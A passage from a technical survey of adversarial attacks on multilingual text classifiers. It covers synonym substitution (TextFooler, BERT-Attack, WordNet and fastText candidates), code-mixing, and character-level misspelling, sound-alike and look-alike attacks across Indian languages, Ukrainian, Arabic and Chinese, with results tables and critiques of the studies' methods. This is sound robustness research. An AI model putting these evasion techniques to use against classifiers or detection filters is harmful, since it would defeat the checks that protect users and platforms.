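| Odia | 0.576 | 0.254 | 0.231 | 0.703 | 0.401 | 0.307 |
| Assamese | 0.572 | 0.350 | 0.340 | 0.676 | 0.431 | 0.322 |
| Bengali | 0.498 | 0.226 | 0.229 | 0.711 | 0.437 | 0.351 |
| Telugu | 0.545 | 0.397 | 0.412 | 0.713 | 0.468 | 0.432 |
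| Marathi | 0.544 | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.696 | 0.476 | 0.390 |
| Kannada | 0.583 | 0.340 | 0.351 | 0.717 | 0.534 | 0.494 |
| Tamil | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.717 | 0.592 | 0.575 |
| Malayalam | 0.566 | 0.485 | 0.496 | 0.727 | 0.601 | 0.584 |

The paraphrase results need careful interpretation. Half of the pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 0.5. IndicBERTv2 scored 0.498 in Hindi and Bengali before any attack, so it had shown no ability to do the task in those languages.

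In Hindi, accuracy fell to 0.027, which means that the number of correct answers dropped from about 997 to about 54. The model had no understanding of paraphrase before the attack, so the fall doesn't show that it lost any. A model that tossed a coin for every text would start at an accuracy of 0.5. If the attack succeeds as soon as one altered text produces the wrong answer, that model's accuracy would fall to 0.25 with one altered text per pair and to about 0.0005 with ten. After-attack accuracy can fall far below chance simply because the attacker gets many attempts at each correct answer and leaves the wrong ones alone.

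Only the Gujarati paraphrase results start from a reasonable accuracy, 0.723. The Gujarati pairs are probably easier than the others. Annotators wrote the pairs separately in each language, and all four encoders in the study scored between 0.72 and 0.84 in Gujarati but no higher than 0.63 in any other language.

The inference results are more informative because the model starts at an average accuracy of 0.714, well above the roughly 0.33 expected from guessing among three labels. Changing the premise reduced accuracy to 0.439, and changing the hypothesis reduced it to 0.367. Hypotheses average nine words, compared with 17 for premises, so each replacement affects a larger share of a hypothesis. The hypothesis also contains the claim the model has to judge, whereas a premise often includes details that don't matter to the answer.

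The attack needed to replace two or three words in a typical review, but less than one word per sentence pair on average. The average for pairs probably includes those the model had already misclassified, which needed no changes.

In these tasks too, the attack success rate correlates with the number of candidates per word, with a rank correlation between 0.87 and 0.91 for each sentence in both tasks. All of these results depend on the same encoder and the same WordNet, so they aren't independent confirmations.

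Changing a word in only one sentence of a pair can change the correct answer, so some of the errors counted on sentence pairs may not be errors. The human ratings cover only reviews, so how often this happened is unknown.

### A test with equal numbers of candidates

An experimenter could control for the supply of synonyms by limiting it, for example by letting the attack try only the closest synonym of each word. That would cut the Hindi supply from 10.8 candidates per word to at most one, but the languages still wouldn't be equal, because many Tamil words have no candidates. The average in the Tamil hypotheses was 0.76 per word. The experimenter would also have to limit how many words the attack may replace, so that it could change no more words in a Hindi review than in its Tamil translation.

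The parallel reviews allow an even stricter test. Since all twelve versions of a review describe the same product in the same way, the attack could target only words, such as "good" or "broken", that have a suitable synonym in every language. If Tamil and Malayalam still lost much less accuracy than Hindi, that would be good evidence of a real difference in robustness.

Running the same test on MuRIL and XLM-R would show whether the difference comes from the languages or from IndicBERTv2. The test would also need human ratings in at least one Dravidian language, because nobody has yet checked whether the synonyms preserve meaning in those languages.

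## Synonym attacks without a suitable WordNet

IndoWordNet gave the attack on Tamil reviews barely one candidate per word, and many languages have no usable WordNet. In such cases, attackers take candidates from ordinary synonym dictionaries, word embeddings, masked language models or, for Chinese, HowNet. These sources can supply far more candidates than a small WordNet, but many of the extra words don't mean the same as the original.

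### Other sources of synonyms

A thesaurus often covers everyday vocabulary well. It lists dictionary forms, so an attacker still needs an inflection tool, and it may list synonyms for all of a word's senses together. Where no good thesaurus exists, researchers can write a short one. *IndicDetect* (2026), a test of programs that detect AI-written text, uses handmade lists of interchangeable words in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil. Its attack replaces every listed word with a random synonym instead of searching for the most harmful one, so it is a milder test than the attacks described so far.

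Word embeddings require only a large amount of text, not a dictionary. TextFooler uses English vectors adjusted by counter-fitting, which keeps antonyms apart. English attacks as recent as *PivotAttack* (2026) still use these vectors. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee found no antonyms among the 30 nearest neighbours of each attacked word, though on average 1.55 of the 30 were other forms of the same word. But counter-fitting requires lists of synonyms and antonyms, which most languages lack.

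Attackers working in languages without a suitable WordNet often use fastText, a free collection of word vectors for 157 languages. It computes a word's vector partly from the short character sequences inside the word. This helps with rare words, but it also places misspellings and inflected forms close to the original word. Antonyms can be close too, because the vectors haven't been adjusted to separate them.

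A masked language model usually produces grammatical substitutes, but they may have a different meaning, such as "dog" for "cat". HowNet has a related weakness, because two words can share most of their basic units of meaning without being synonyms, as the names of two fruits might.

### A Ukrainian dictionary with automatic inflection

Mudryi and Ignatenko (2025), in *Precision vs. Perturbation*, ran the first systematic test of synonym attacks in Ukrainian. They first considered fastText embeddings, but the 15 nearest neighbours of *khoroshyi* ("good") included words for "not good" and "bad". They therefore used an online synonym dictionary with 15,000 entries. It also had problems, such as listing *posipaka* ("henchman") as a synonym of *pes* ("dog"). They removed duplicates, variants of the same word and any antonyms they could find in a second dictionary, and added some synonyms by hand.

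The resulting dictionary has a median of 16 synonyms per word and an average of 29, compared with 10.8 candidates per word for Hindi in IndoWordNet. The program pymorphy2 puts each synonym into the same grammatical form as the word it replaces. The attack can therefore find and replace inflected words, which the attack on Indian languages probably could not do.

They used three collections of texts:

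- about 15,000 customer reviews with ratings from one to five stars, averaging 25 words
- 150,000 news headlines in five topics, averaging 11 words
- 3,800 posts from the messaging service Telegram, labelled as manipulative or not, averaging 83 words

On each collection, they fine-tuned Ukr-RoBERTa, which was pretrained only on Ukrainian text, and two multilingual models, XLM-R base and a sentence encoder they call SBERT.

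Before running full attacks, they tested how much a single synonym could lower accuracy. They took the 1,000 most frequent words in each collection and tried every synonym of those words in each correctly classified test text, one replacement at a time. Counting only the most harmful replacement for each text, accuracy fell by 9 to 13 percentage points on reviews, 3 to 7 on posts and 3 to 6 on headlines.

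They then adapted TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which can replace several words. Their version of TextFooler takes candidate words from the dictionary and requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.7. Their version of BERT-Attack takes candidates from the large version of XLM-R. They dropped BERT-Attack's search through combinations of word pieces because it rarely produced valid Ukrainian words and would have taken much more computation.

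| Texts | Model | Accuracy before | After TextFooler | After BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Ukr-RoBERTa | 76.3% | 36.0% | 63.3% |
| Reviews | XLM-R | 77.9% | 49.7% | 67.3% |
| Reviews | SBERT | 77.6% | 49.7% | 64.8% |
| Headlines | Ukr-RoBERTa | 98.8% or 88.6% | 73.2% | 78.9% |
| Headlines | XLM-R | 93.5% | 83.0% | 69.1% |
| Headlines | SBERT | 93.5% | 82.7% | 66.4% |
| Posts | Ukr-RoBERTa | 81.4% | 47.7% | 58.4% |
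| Posts | XLM-R | 80.1% | 47.4% | 61.5% |
| Posts | SBERT | 81.7% | 45.0% | 57.1% |

The paper gives Ukr-RoBERTa's starting accuracy on headlines as 98.83% in the BERT-Attack results but 88.55% in the TextFooler results. Which model is most robust to BERT-Attack depends on the figure used. XLM-R lost an average of 17.9 points across the three collections under that attack. Ukr-RoBERTa lost 18.6 points if the higher figure is right but only 15.2 if the lower one is, which would make it the most robust of the three models. Under TextFooler, Ukr-RoBERTa lost the most on average with either figure.

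TextFooler did more damage than BERT-Attack on reviews and posts, but less on headlines. One possible reason is that BERT-Attack's language model can swap names, which a synonym dictionary rarely lists. In a headline about Poland and France building a tank, BERT-Attack replaced Poland with Ukraine, and the predicted topic changed from politics to general news.

About 71% of the reviews have five stars, so a program that always answered "five" would be right about 71% of the time, and no attack could change its answers. Before the attack, the fine-tuned models were only five to seven percentage points more accurate than that. Many of the errors under attack may be small. In one example, replacing "high-quality" with "durable" in praise of a suit and making one other change lowered the predicted rating from five stars to four. Even a careful reader might not be sure which rating the customer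 gave.

### How good the Ukrainian substitutes were

Mudryi and Ignatenko reviewed 100 examples for each attack on each collection, 900 in total. They counted a replacement as good only if it kept the original word's meaning and grammatical form. The ranges in the last two columns cover the three collections.

| Attack | Good, reviews | Good, headlines | Good, posts | Wrong meaning | Ungrammatical |
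|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 40% | 28% | 23% | 48–68% | 8–12% |
| TextFooler | 51% | 38% | 38% | 40–57% | 5–9% |
| BERT-Attack | 40% | 36% | 42% | 54–61% | 0–6% |

Automatic inflection seems to have worked well, since at most 9% of TextFooler's replacements were ungrammatical. Changes in meaning were a larger problem. For example, the Ukrainian word *komanda* can mean a team or an order, and TextFooler changed "teams" to "commands" in a headline about Formula 1 teams showing their new cars. The classifier then changed the headline's label from sport to technology.

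BERT-Attack made different mistakes, such as turning a review that praised fresh, fragrant biscuits into one that praised fresh, fragrant milk. The ten replacements that most often fooled a model included "billion" to "million" and "Lviv region" to "Donbas", a different part of Ukraine. In the paper's own counts, an average of 42% of TextFooler's replacements were good, compared with 39% of BERT-Attack's, and BERT-Attack was better only on grammar. The paper nevertheless describes BERT-Attack's substitutions as the best overall.

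Some of the classifiers' new answers may even have been right, because a substitution could change the meaning of a review. In a four-star review of a set of pens and pencils, TextFooler changed "everything smells", which in Ukrainian suggests a pleasant smell, to "everything will stink", and the predicted rating fell to three stars. The accuracy losses in Ukrainian are therefore an upper estimate of the losses that real synonyms would cause with the same search method.

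### TextFooler in up to 70 languages

Lent (2025), in *Beyond Weaponization*, tested many more languages by dropping most of the quality checks. The attack takes the 50 nearest fastText neighbours of each word and keeps those with a similarity of at least 0.6. It uses no stop-word list, part-of-speech check or sentence encoder, because most of the languages lack at least one of these tools. It accepts the first altered text that changes the label, whereas TextFooler itself picks the one most similar to the original text.

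Lent used two collections with parallel texts in all the languages. SIB200 contains short passages from Wikimedia sites on seven topics, and Taxi1500 contains Bible verses on six. The single-language models come from Goldfish, a family of small models each trained on 5 megabytes to 1 gigabyte of text. The multilingual models are mBERT, two sizes of XLM-R, and Glot500, which covers 511 languages. Lent repeated each experiment three times.

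The table gives average attack success rates for the 45 languages that all eight models were trained on. "Low", "medium" and "high" refer to how much text and how many tools exist for a language.

| Model | Wikimedia, low | Wikimedia, medium | Wikimedia, high | Bible, low | Bible, medium | Bible, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish, 5 MB | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Goldfish, 10 MB | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
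| Goldfish, 100 MB | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Goldfish, 1 GB | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| mBERT | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| XLM-R, base | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| XLM-R, large | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Glot500 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

On the Wikimedia passages, the attack succeeded less often in high-resource languages with every model. But on the Bible verses, medium-resource languages were the most vulnerable, and low-resource languages were about as robust as high-resource ones. So the amount of text and tools available for a language doesn't by itself predict its robustness.

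The low-resource group is also small and unusual, with eight entries: Marathi, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Telugu, Kyrgyz and Norwegian, which appears twice with the same test texts. The full set of 70 languages includes 29 low-resource ones, and its gap on the Wikimedia passages is wider. The attack succeeded against the large XLM-R 53% of the time in low-resource languages and 24% in high-resource ones. But each model's average leaves out languages that model had not seen, so the models are no longer compared on the same languages.

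Lent also ran a simpler attack that translates each text into Zulu and back. It succeeded against the large XLM-R only 11% to 15% of the time on the Wikimedia passages, and Lent warns that tests based on translation may underestimate the danger. But TextFooler has an advantage in this comparison because it can try many altered versions of each text, while the translation attack tries only one.

### Synonyms that were really misspellings

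To check the altered texts, Lent asked native or highly proficient speakers of eight languages to judge ten pairs each, all from the Wikimedia passages. The altered text kept its original topic in 75 of the 80 pairs (94%). In one of the other five, "people" had become "tourists", which could change a passage's topic from science to travel.

The speakers also recorded what kind of change the attack had made.

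| Change | Share of the 80 pairs |
|---|---|
| Synonym | 36.25% |
| Typo | 25% |
| Synonym and typo | 6.25% |
| Other, such as a wrong ending or an antonym | 32.5% |

Nearly a third of the altered texts therefore contained a typing error, although the attack only replaces whole words. This is probably because fastText learns its vectors from large amounts of ordinary text, which contain misspellings, and a misspelled word shares most of its character sequences with the correct one. The nearest neighbours of "government" may well include "goverment", and replacing one with the other is effectively a character-level change.

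Only 36% of the altered texts were both fluent and grammatical, and even that figure is generous because the instructions allowed "synonym" to mean any word used in a similar context. The high share of unchanged labels is compatible with this low quality, since a passage about volcanoes is still about volcanoes after a few clumsy replacements. The Ukrainian review applied a stricter test, whether each word had kept its meaning, and found that it usually had not.

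Lent's success rates therefore measure robustness to a mixture of related words, wrong endings and misspellings. The mixture may also differ between languages. fastText's neighbours are probably less reliable in languages where it was trained on less text, so some of the extra success in low-resource languages could come from worse candidates. The human check covered ten pairs per language, which is too few to show whether this happened.

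An attacker could filter out most misspellings and many inflected forms by rejecting any candidate that differs from the original word by only one or two characters, though this would also remove a few real synonyms with similar spelling. In their BERT-Attack, Mudryi and Ignatenko used a more precise filter that rejects a candidate if it has the same dictionary form as the original word. That requires a good program for analysing word forms, which many of Lent's languages don't have.

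### Earlier attacks on Arabic and Chinese

Norah Alshahrani and colleagues presented the first word-level attack on Arabic in *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2024). They used a masked language model, an Arabic BERT, to generate 50 candidate words for each position, then checked the part of speech and required a sentence similarity of 0.8. They attacked another Arabic BERT model and two older kinds of neural network. The attack succeeded on 50% to 51% of hotel reviews and 25% to 30% of social media posts, with little difference between the three models.

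They nevertheless conclude that BERT is more vulnerable, because its average prediction score fell by 15 to 27 points while the older networks' scores fell by less than 6. But those scores started at only 32% to 47%, compared with about 90% for BERT, so they had less room to fall.

Four native speakers rated the altered hotel reviews highly for similar meaning, with averages of 87% to 89% of the maximum. These averages don't rule out individual failures, and in two examples the classifier's new answer is arguably correct. In a review labeled "good", the attack changed the opening word from "good" to "excellent", and the classifier changed its answer to "excellent". In a social media post, the attack changed "May God have mercy on Nadine", a phrase of condolence, to "May God protect Nadine", and the predicted sentiment changed from negative to positive.

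*Expanding Scope* (Liu, Cai and Qi, 2023) compared HowNet with a masked language model as sources of substitute words in Chinese. Written Chinese has no spaces, so a program first had to divide each text into words. HowNet then supplied the five most similar words for each one. The HowNet attack succeeded 81% of the time against a Chinese BERT model that classified shopping reviews. When sentence similarity also had to be above 0.9, it succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 48% for the masked-model attack.

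Four volunteers then scored examples that had passed the similarity check. On a scale from 1 to 5, HowNet's examples averaged 2.9 for keeping the original label and 2.7 for fluency. The masked model's examples scored 3.4 and 3.7. Examples that replaced characters with homophones, a common mistake when typing Chinese, scored 4.4 and 4.3.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the classifier resists common synonyms and that the attack therefore succeeds mainly with distant and unusual ones. This can happen with any source of candidates. If a classifier handles most real synonyms correctly, the attack keeps searching until it reaches a word that isn't a synonym, so the successful substitutions will be worse synonyms than the candidates overall.

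### Words from other languages

A bilingual dictionary can also supply replacements. In *Code-Mixing on Sesame Street*, Tan and Joty (2021) replaced English words with their translations into other languages, imitating the way multilingual people mix languages in conversation. To avoid translations with the wrong sense, they translated the whole sentence and kept a dictionary translation only if it also appeared there. If "bank" occurs in a sentence about a river, the translated sentence should contain the word for a riverbank, so the filter would reject the word for a financial institution.

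The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With words from 12 other languages, the accuracy of the large XLM-R fell from 81.1% to 6.1% without the filter and to 28.3% with it. The filter left only about one candidate per language, so the smaller drop may not mean that wrong senses had caused much of the damage. When Tan and Joty kept the filter and raised the number of languages in the dataset from 13 to 31, accuracy fell to 8.8%. As with the Indian languages, the number of candidates made a large difference.

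A second version, which replaces whole phrases, as in "We didn't know where les gens allaient", reduced XLM-R's accuracy from 79.9% to 8.2%. Random replacements reduced it only to 75.0%, so the model can handle a lot of language mixing when the replacements aren't chosen to cause errors. The attack's worst cases are also far from normal speech. One combines English with Russian, Swahili and Chinese, and very few people could read it.

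### Do multilingual models resist synonyms better?

The Arabic and Chinese studies attacked only single-language models, and Tan and Joty attacked only multilingual ones. The Ukrainian study, Lent's study, and the Bangla study by Ahmed and colleagues tested both kinds. The Bangla models had already gone through adversarial training, in which developers add altered texts with their correct labels to the training data. The table gives attack success rates, which for Ukrainian can be calculated from the accuracies above.

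| Texts and attack | Single-language model | XLM-R, base | Other multilingual models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian reviews, TextFooler | 0.53 | 0.36 | SBERT 0.36 |
| Ukrainian headlines, TextFooler | 0.26 or 0.17 | 0.11 | SBERT 0.12 |
| Ukrainian posts, TextFooler | 0.41 | 0.41 | SBERT 0.45 |
| Ukrainian reviews, BERT-Attack | 0.17 | 0.14 | SBERT 0.16 |
| Ukrainian headlines, BERT-Attack | 0.20 or 0.11 | 0.26 | SBERT 0.29 |
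| Ukrainian posts, BERT-Attack | 0.28 | 0.23 | SBERT 0.30 |
| Bangla sentiment, TextFooler | BanglaBERT 0.37 | 0.30 | MuRIL 0.21, IndicBERTv2 0.33 |
| Wikimedia, medium-resource languages, Lent's TextFooler | Goldfish (1 GB) 0.45 | 0.41 | mBERT 0.50, Glot500 0.45 |

XLM-R was usually harder to fool than the single-language model, but the other multilingual models had mixed results. In Bangla, IndicBERTv2's results were much closer to BanglaBERT's than to MuRIL's. Ahmed and colleagues attribute MuRIL's success to its broader subword vocabulary, but this seems doubtful because IndicBERTv2 splits Indian-language words into equally few pieces and did considerably worse. They also ran each experiment only once and didn't report how the models performed before adversarial training.

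The Ukrainian study may have made XLM-R look slightly more robust than it is. TextFooler checked sentence similarity with an encoder that was a version of XLM-R, and it rejected altered texts whose representations in that encoder were too far from the original's. Those may be the same texts that would have fooled an XLM-R classifier. The effect is probably small, because the similarity threshold was only 0.7.

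Lent concludes that both size and multilinguality matter, and that single-language models are often too small to be secure. However, the total sizes are misleading, because XLM-R uses many of its parameters to store its vocabulary. The base XLM-R has 279 million parameters and the largest Goldfish models have 125 million. Models of this size typically use 768 numbers for each vocabulary entry, so XLM-R's 250,000 entries take up 192 million parameters and Goldfish's 50,000 take up 38 million. That leaves about 87 million parameters in each model for processing the sentence, yet XLM-R still resisted the attack better in every group of languages.

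Its advantage could come from learning many languages, from learning from far more text, or from its design, which uses the context on both sides of each word, while Goldfish models read from left to right. Lent's results give little support to the first explanation, because three models that each cover between 4 and 26 languages didn't consistently beat single-language models of similar size. To isolate the effect of adding languages, researchers would have to train two networks of the same design on the same amount of text in the target language, and add other languages to only one of them.

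## How character changes affect multilingual models

A synonym attack usually swaps one familiar token for another. But a misspelling such as "doctro" for "doctor" probably isn't in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits it into smaller pieces.

### One changed letter, several new tokens

*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., 2025) shows how existing tokenizers split the two spellings. ByT5, the last in the table, uses bytes as tokens, so each English letter is one token.

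| Tokenizer | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT | doctor | doc + tro |
| GPT-2 | doctor | doct + ro |
| Llama 3.2 | doctor | do + ct + ro |
| ByT5 | d + o + c + t + o + r | d + o + c + t + r + o |

The new pieces, "doc" and "tro", have little to do with medicine. "Doc" could also begin "document", and "tro" means nothing by itself, so the model has to infer from the context that together they mean "doctor".

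In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured the disruption as token-edit distance, the smallest number of tokens one must add, remove or replace to turn one sequence into another. Changing the token "doctor" to "doc" and "tro" takes two edits, while replacing it with a one-token synonym would take one. Across five English tokenizers, replacing a random letter changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting a whole word changed 1.0 to 1.7.

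They also report that altering 10% of the letters disturbs 6 to 10 times as many tokens as deleting 10% of the words. But if each letter has a 10% chance of being altered, about 41% of five-letter words will contain at least one error, so much of that ratio comes from damaging more words. In their accuracy tests, nine English sentence encoders kept 87% to 89% of their score on a similarity task when 10% of the words were missing, but only 51% to 63% when 10% of the letters were wrong. This gap may also come partly from damaging more words.

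The number of changed tokens only partly determines the damage. At equal token-edit distance, deleting a word moved the sentence's vector about three times as far as misspelling one, presumably because the pieces of a misspelled word still carry some information about it. Some harmful misspellings don't split the word. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, 6 of 14 models got it wrong, although both words have their own tokens. A misspelling can also produce a more sensible split. Two of the tokenizers split the Turkish word *saatteki* ("in the hour") into *sa*, *atte* and *ki*, but they split the misspelling *saatdeki* into *saat*, *de* and *ki*, which are the word's actual parts.

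*SuTRA* (2026) tested 10,000 words each in Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati. With two common types of tokenizer, small changes to a word's spelling or ending often changed the tokens for its root, which carries most of its meaning. A tokenizer designed to keep roots intact almost eliminated the problem.

It is harder to establish whether character changes reduce accuracy more in other languages than in English. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models that differ only in their tokenizers, then asked each one 40 simple questions in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. With typing errors and similar noise, the models lost 15% of their original accuracy in English and 21% in the other languages. But one non-English test used Chinese questions written in Latin letters without spaces, on which models typically lost about half of their accuracy. Without that test, the non-English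 loss would be roughly 18%.

### Why typing errors differ between scripts

Attackers working in English can choose from many kinds of character change.

| Change | Example | Usual cause |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | terrible → terriible | typing |
| Deletion | terrible → terible | typing |
| Swap | terrible → terrilbe | typing |
| Random substitution | terrible → terqible | rare outside tests |
| Keyboard slip | terrible → tertible | hitting a neighbouring key |
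| Look-alike | terrible → terrib1e | scanning, or deliberate disguise |
| Sound-alike | terrible → terrable | spelling by ear, speech recognition |
| Lost diacritic | café → cafe | a keyboard without accents |

Most character-level changes are designed for alphabets, in which each letter is a small part of a word. In Chinese, a character usually stands for a whole syllable with its own meaning, so deleting one can remove a word. Lent notes that attacks on Chinese therefore replace characters with others that sound or look similar. Such errors are natural because many people type the sound of a word in Latin letters and pick the character from a list. They might choose 再 ("again") instead of 在 ("at"), both pronounced *zài*. The effect on tokens also differs from English because mBERT's tokenizer treats each Chinese character as a separate token. A wrong character therefore replaces one known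 token with another, much as a synonym does.

Diacritics cause a different problem in Arabic, where writers normally leave out the marks for short vowels, so added marks are unusual. In Farsi, which uses the Arabic script, adding these optional marks reduced accuracy by an average of 41% for the models in the study by Altıntaş and colleagues. Lent notes that deleting or swapping letters at the start or end of an Arabic word can create combinations that the script doesn't allow.

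Laatyaoui and Saber (2026), in *Adversarial examples in Arabic language*, tested an attack that imitates two mistakes Arabic writers make. It replaces the plain consonants *s*, *d* and *t* with their "emphatic" counterparts, which sound similar, or adds the letter *alif* to the end of a word. One review praised a collection of articles and thanked the author, Yasser Hareb. The attack changed five words in it, including "Yasser", where it replaced the *s*, and the classifier changed its label from positive to negative.

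Such successes were rare. Changing one, two or five words reduced accuracy by an average of only 3.44%. One reason is that the attack makes a single predetermined change to each chosen word without comparing alternatives. Another may be that the classifier was built on an English BERT model. Its vocabulary probably contains hardly any whole Arabic words, so the tokenizer would already have split the text into letters, leaving few familiar tokens to break.

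Character-level attacks also need separate rules for Indian scripts. A vowel that follows a consonant usually appears as a sign attached to that consonant, and neighbouring consonants can merge into a single shape called a conjunct. Inserting a random vowel sign can therefore produce a sequence that no reader would accept as writing. Ghosh and colleagues avoided this by replacing consonants only with consonants and vowels only with vowels.

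### Three attacks on four encoders

Ghosh and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the new letter. The random attack allows any letter of the same type. The sound-alike attack swaps short and long vowels, consonants formed at the same place in the mouth, or *s*-like sounds. The look-alike attack swaps similar letters, such as घ (*gha*) and ध (*dha*) in Hindi, using lists that an expert compiled for nine scripts. It also swaps the parts of conjuncts. Each candidate changes one letter of a word.

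The table shows average accuracy on the product reviews before and after each attack. The last column shows the average share of words that the random attack changed.

| Encoder | Before | Random | Sound-alike | Look-alike | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndicBERTv2 | 0.937 | 0.194 | 0.276 | 0.462 | 17.0% |
| MuRIL | 0.855 | 0.101 | 0.189 | 0.234 | 10.9% |
| XLM-R | 0.814 | 0.176 | 0.237 | 0.373 | 10.1% |
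| mBERT | 0.636 | 0.082 | 0.150 | 0.208 | 7.8% |

IndicBERTv2 has the highest accuracy after every attack, and Ghosh and colleagues call it the most robust of the four on reviews. But it already had much of its lead over XLM-R before the attacks. The attack success rates calculated from these averages are almost the same for the two encoders: 0.79 and 0.78 with random letters, 0.71 for both with sound-alikes, and 0.51 and 0.54 with look-alikes.

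The attack had to change an average of 17.0% of the words to fool IndicBERTv2, compared with 10.1% for XLM-R, which is better evidence that IndicBERTv2 is more robust. These averages may include reviews that an encoder misclassified before the attack, which needed no changes, but XLM-R misclassified far too few to explain the gap.

Tokenization can't explain the ranking by itself. MuRIL and IndicBERTv2 both split Indian-language words into 1.7 pieces on average, yet the random attack overturned 88% of MuRIL's correct answers and 79% of IndicBERTv2's. XLM-R, which splits words into 2.2 pieces, did as well as IndicBERTv2 on this measure.

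On the inference task, the encoders' scores fell by more similar amounts. Random changes to the premise reduced IndicBERTv2's score from 0.714 to 0.214, MuRIL's from 0.725 to 0.188 and XLM-R's from 0.695 to 0.203. Changing the hypothesis instead reduced all three scores to between 0.09 and 0.10. In one Bengali pair, two sound-alike changes in the premise, *kakhanō* ("ever") to *khakhanō* and *karēni* ("did not") to *karēnī*, changed the prediction from "entailment" to "contradiction".

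### More misspellings to choose from

The random-letter attack did the most damage and the look-alike attack the least. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to the number of candidates each attack had, and their figures for IndicBERTv2 support this explanation. Averaged over the twelve languages, the random-letter attack had 5.0 candidates per word, the sound-alike attack 3.6 and the look-alike attack 1.3.

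The crude model applied earlier to synonyms, with the same chance $p$ of success for every candidate, can show how far this explanation goes. A review has 23.7 words on average, so the look-alike attack had about 30 candidates per review. It left 0.462 of the original 0.937 standing, which gives

$$(1-p)^{30} \approx \frac{0.462}{0.937} \approx 0.49, \qquad p \approx 0.024$$

| Attack | Candidates per review | Accuracy after | Chance per candidate |
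|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 118 | 0.194 | 1.3% |
| Sound-alike | 84 | 0.276 | 1.4% |
| Look-alike | 30 | 0.462 | 2.4% |

Look-alike substitutions were the most effective per candidate. This probably doesn't mean that they are inherently more harmful, because different misspellings of the same word tend to have similar effects, so the tenth adds less than the first. Accuracy was higher after the look-alike attack because it had fewer candidates to try, so the higher accuracy isn't evidence that the encoder handles look-alike letters better.

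The random attack could have been even stronger. It used only five candidates per word, evidently about one random replacement per letter. The words average about six letters, and a script such as Devanagari, used for Hindi, has more than 30 consonants, so a typical word has over a hundred possible one-letter changes.

### Consonants, vowels and Tamil

Ghosh and colleagues also tested parts of the sound-alike attack separately. In most languages, changing consonants reduced IndicBERTv2's accuracy on reviews more than changing vowels did.

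| Language | After consonant changes | After vowel changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.368 | 0.456 |
| Hindi | 0.376 | 0.486 |
| Marathi | 0.401 | 0.496 |
| Bodo | 0.239 | 0.194 |
| Malayalam | 0.558 | 0.517 |
| Tamil | 0.922 | 0.346 |

They name Tamil as the only exception, although Bodo and Malayalam also differ slightly in the opposite direction. The Tamil result is extreme, since consonant changes barely moved accuracy from the original 0.948.

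Devanagari has separate letters for *ka*, *kha*, *ga* and *gha*, which differ in voicing and aspiration. Tamil uses one letter for all four, so writers can't confuse them in writing. When the attack was limited to adding or removing aspiration, it could therefore change only 0.2% of Tamil words.

Ghosh and colleagues made this worse by writing their list of sound-alikes for Devanagari and converting it to the other scripts with a program. The converted list misses most of the confusions specific to Tamil, such as those between its several letters for *l*-like and *n*-like sounds, which even native speakers mix up. A score of 0.922 is therefore very little evidence of how IndicBERTv2 handles the consonant errors that Tamil writers make.

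Exchanging *s*-like sounds lowered accuracy the least in almost every language, and never to below 0.78. Few words contain such a sound, which again limited how many words the attack could change.

### A script missing from mBERT's vocabulary

The mBERT averages cover only 11 languages because the model's vocabulary lacks the Odia script. Its tokenizer replaces Odia words with the same "unknown word" token, so a classifier can learn little from an Odia review beyond its length.

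Character-level attacks can't test mBERT's robustness in Odia, because the model treats Odia words as unknown. Changing a letter replaces one unknown word with another, which leaves the model's input unchanged. Ghosh and colleagues were right to leave mBERT out, because counting these failed attacks would make it look perfectly robust.

The same failure can affect single words in a language the model covers. Altıntaş and colleagues found that mBERT's tokenizer converts the correct Turkish word *ineğin* ("the cow's") to an unknown token but splits the misspelling *inekin* into two ordinary tokens.

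### What Hindi and Bengali speakers made of the changes

A character change is supposed to leave the text understandable. Ghosh and colleagues checked this with much the same procedure they used for synonyms. Three native Hindi speakers and three native Bengali speakers judged 50 reviews for each attack. The maximum is 5 for grammar ratings and 1 for similarity scores. Arrows in the table point from the original reviews to the altered ones.

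| Language | Change | Matched the official label | Grammar | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Sound-alike | 94% → 90% | 4.61 → 4.28 | 0.887 |
| Hindi | Look-alike | 98% → 86% | 4.63 → 3.84 | 0.843 |
| Hindi | Random | 94% → 86% | 4.58 → 3.41 | 0.789 |
| Bengali | Sound-alike | 91% → 82% | 4.16 → 3.90 | 0.860 |
| Bengali | Look-alike | 94% → 80% | 4.25 → 3.72 | 0.848 |
| Bengali | Random | 98% → 68% | 4.28 → 3.38 | 0.797 |

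Random changes got the lowest ratings for grammar and similarity in both languages. In Bengali they also changed what people understood, since the judges disagreed with the official label for almost a third of the altered reviews. The random attack therefore overstates how often the encoders fail on text that people can still read.

Sound-alike changes got the best ratings, but the judges listened to recordings of those reviews and read the others. A long vowel in place of a short one is easy to miss by ear but may be obvious on the page. The ratings support the idea that these errors could slip through speech recognition, but they don't show that a reader would overlook them.

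### Models that work with bytes

If the damage comes from broken tokens, one remedy is a model without a subword vocabulary, such as ByT5, which processes text as bytes. In UTF-8, the Hindi letter *ka* is E0 A4 95 and *kha* is E0 A4 96, so replacing one with the other changes one byte and leaves the rest of the word intact. ByT5 can also represent every script, because every character has a byte encoding.

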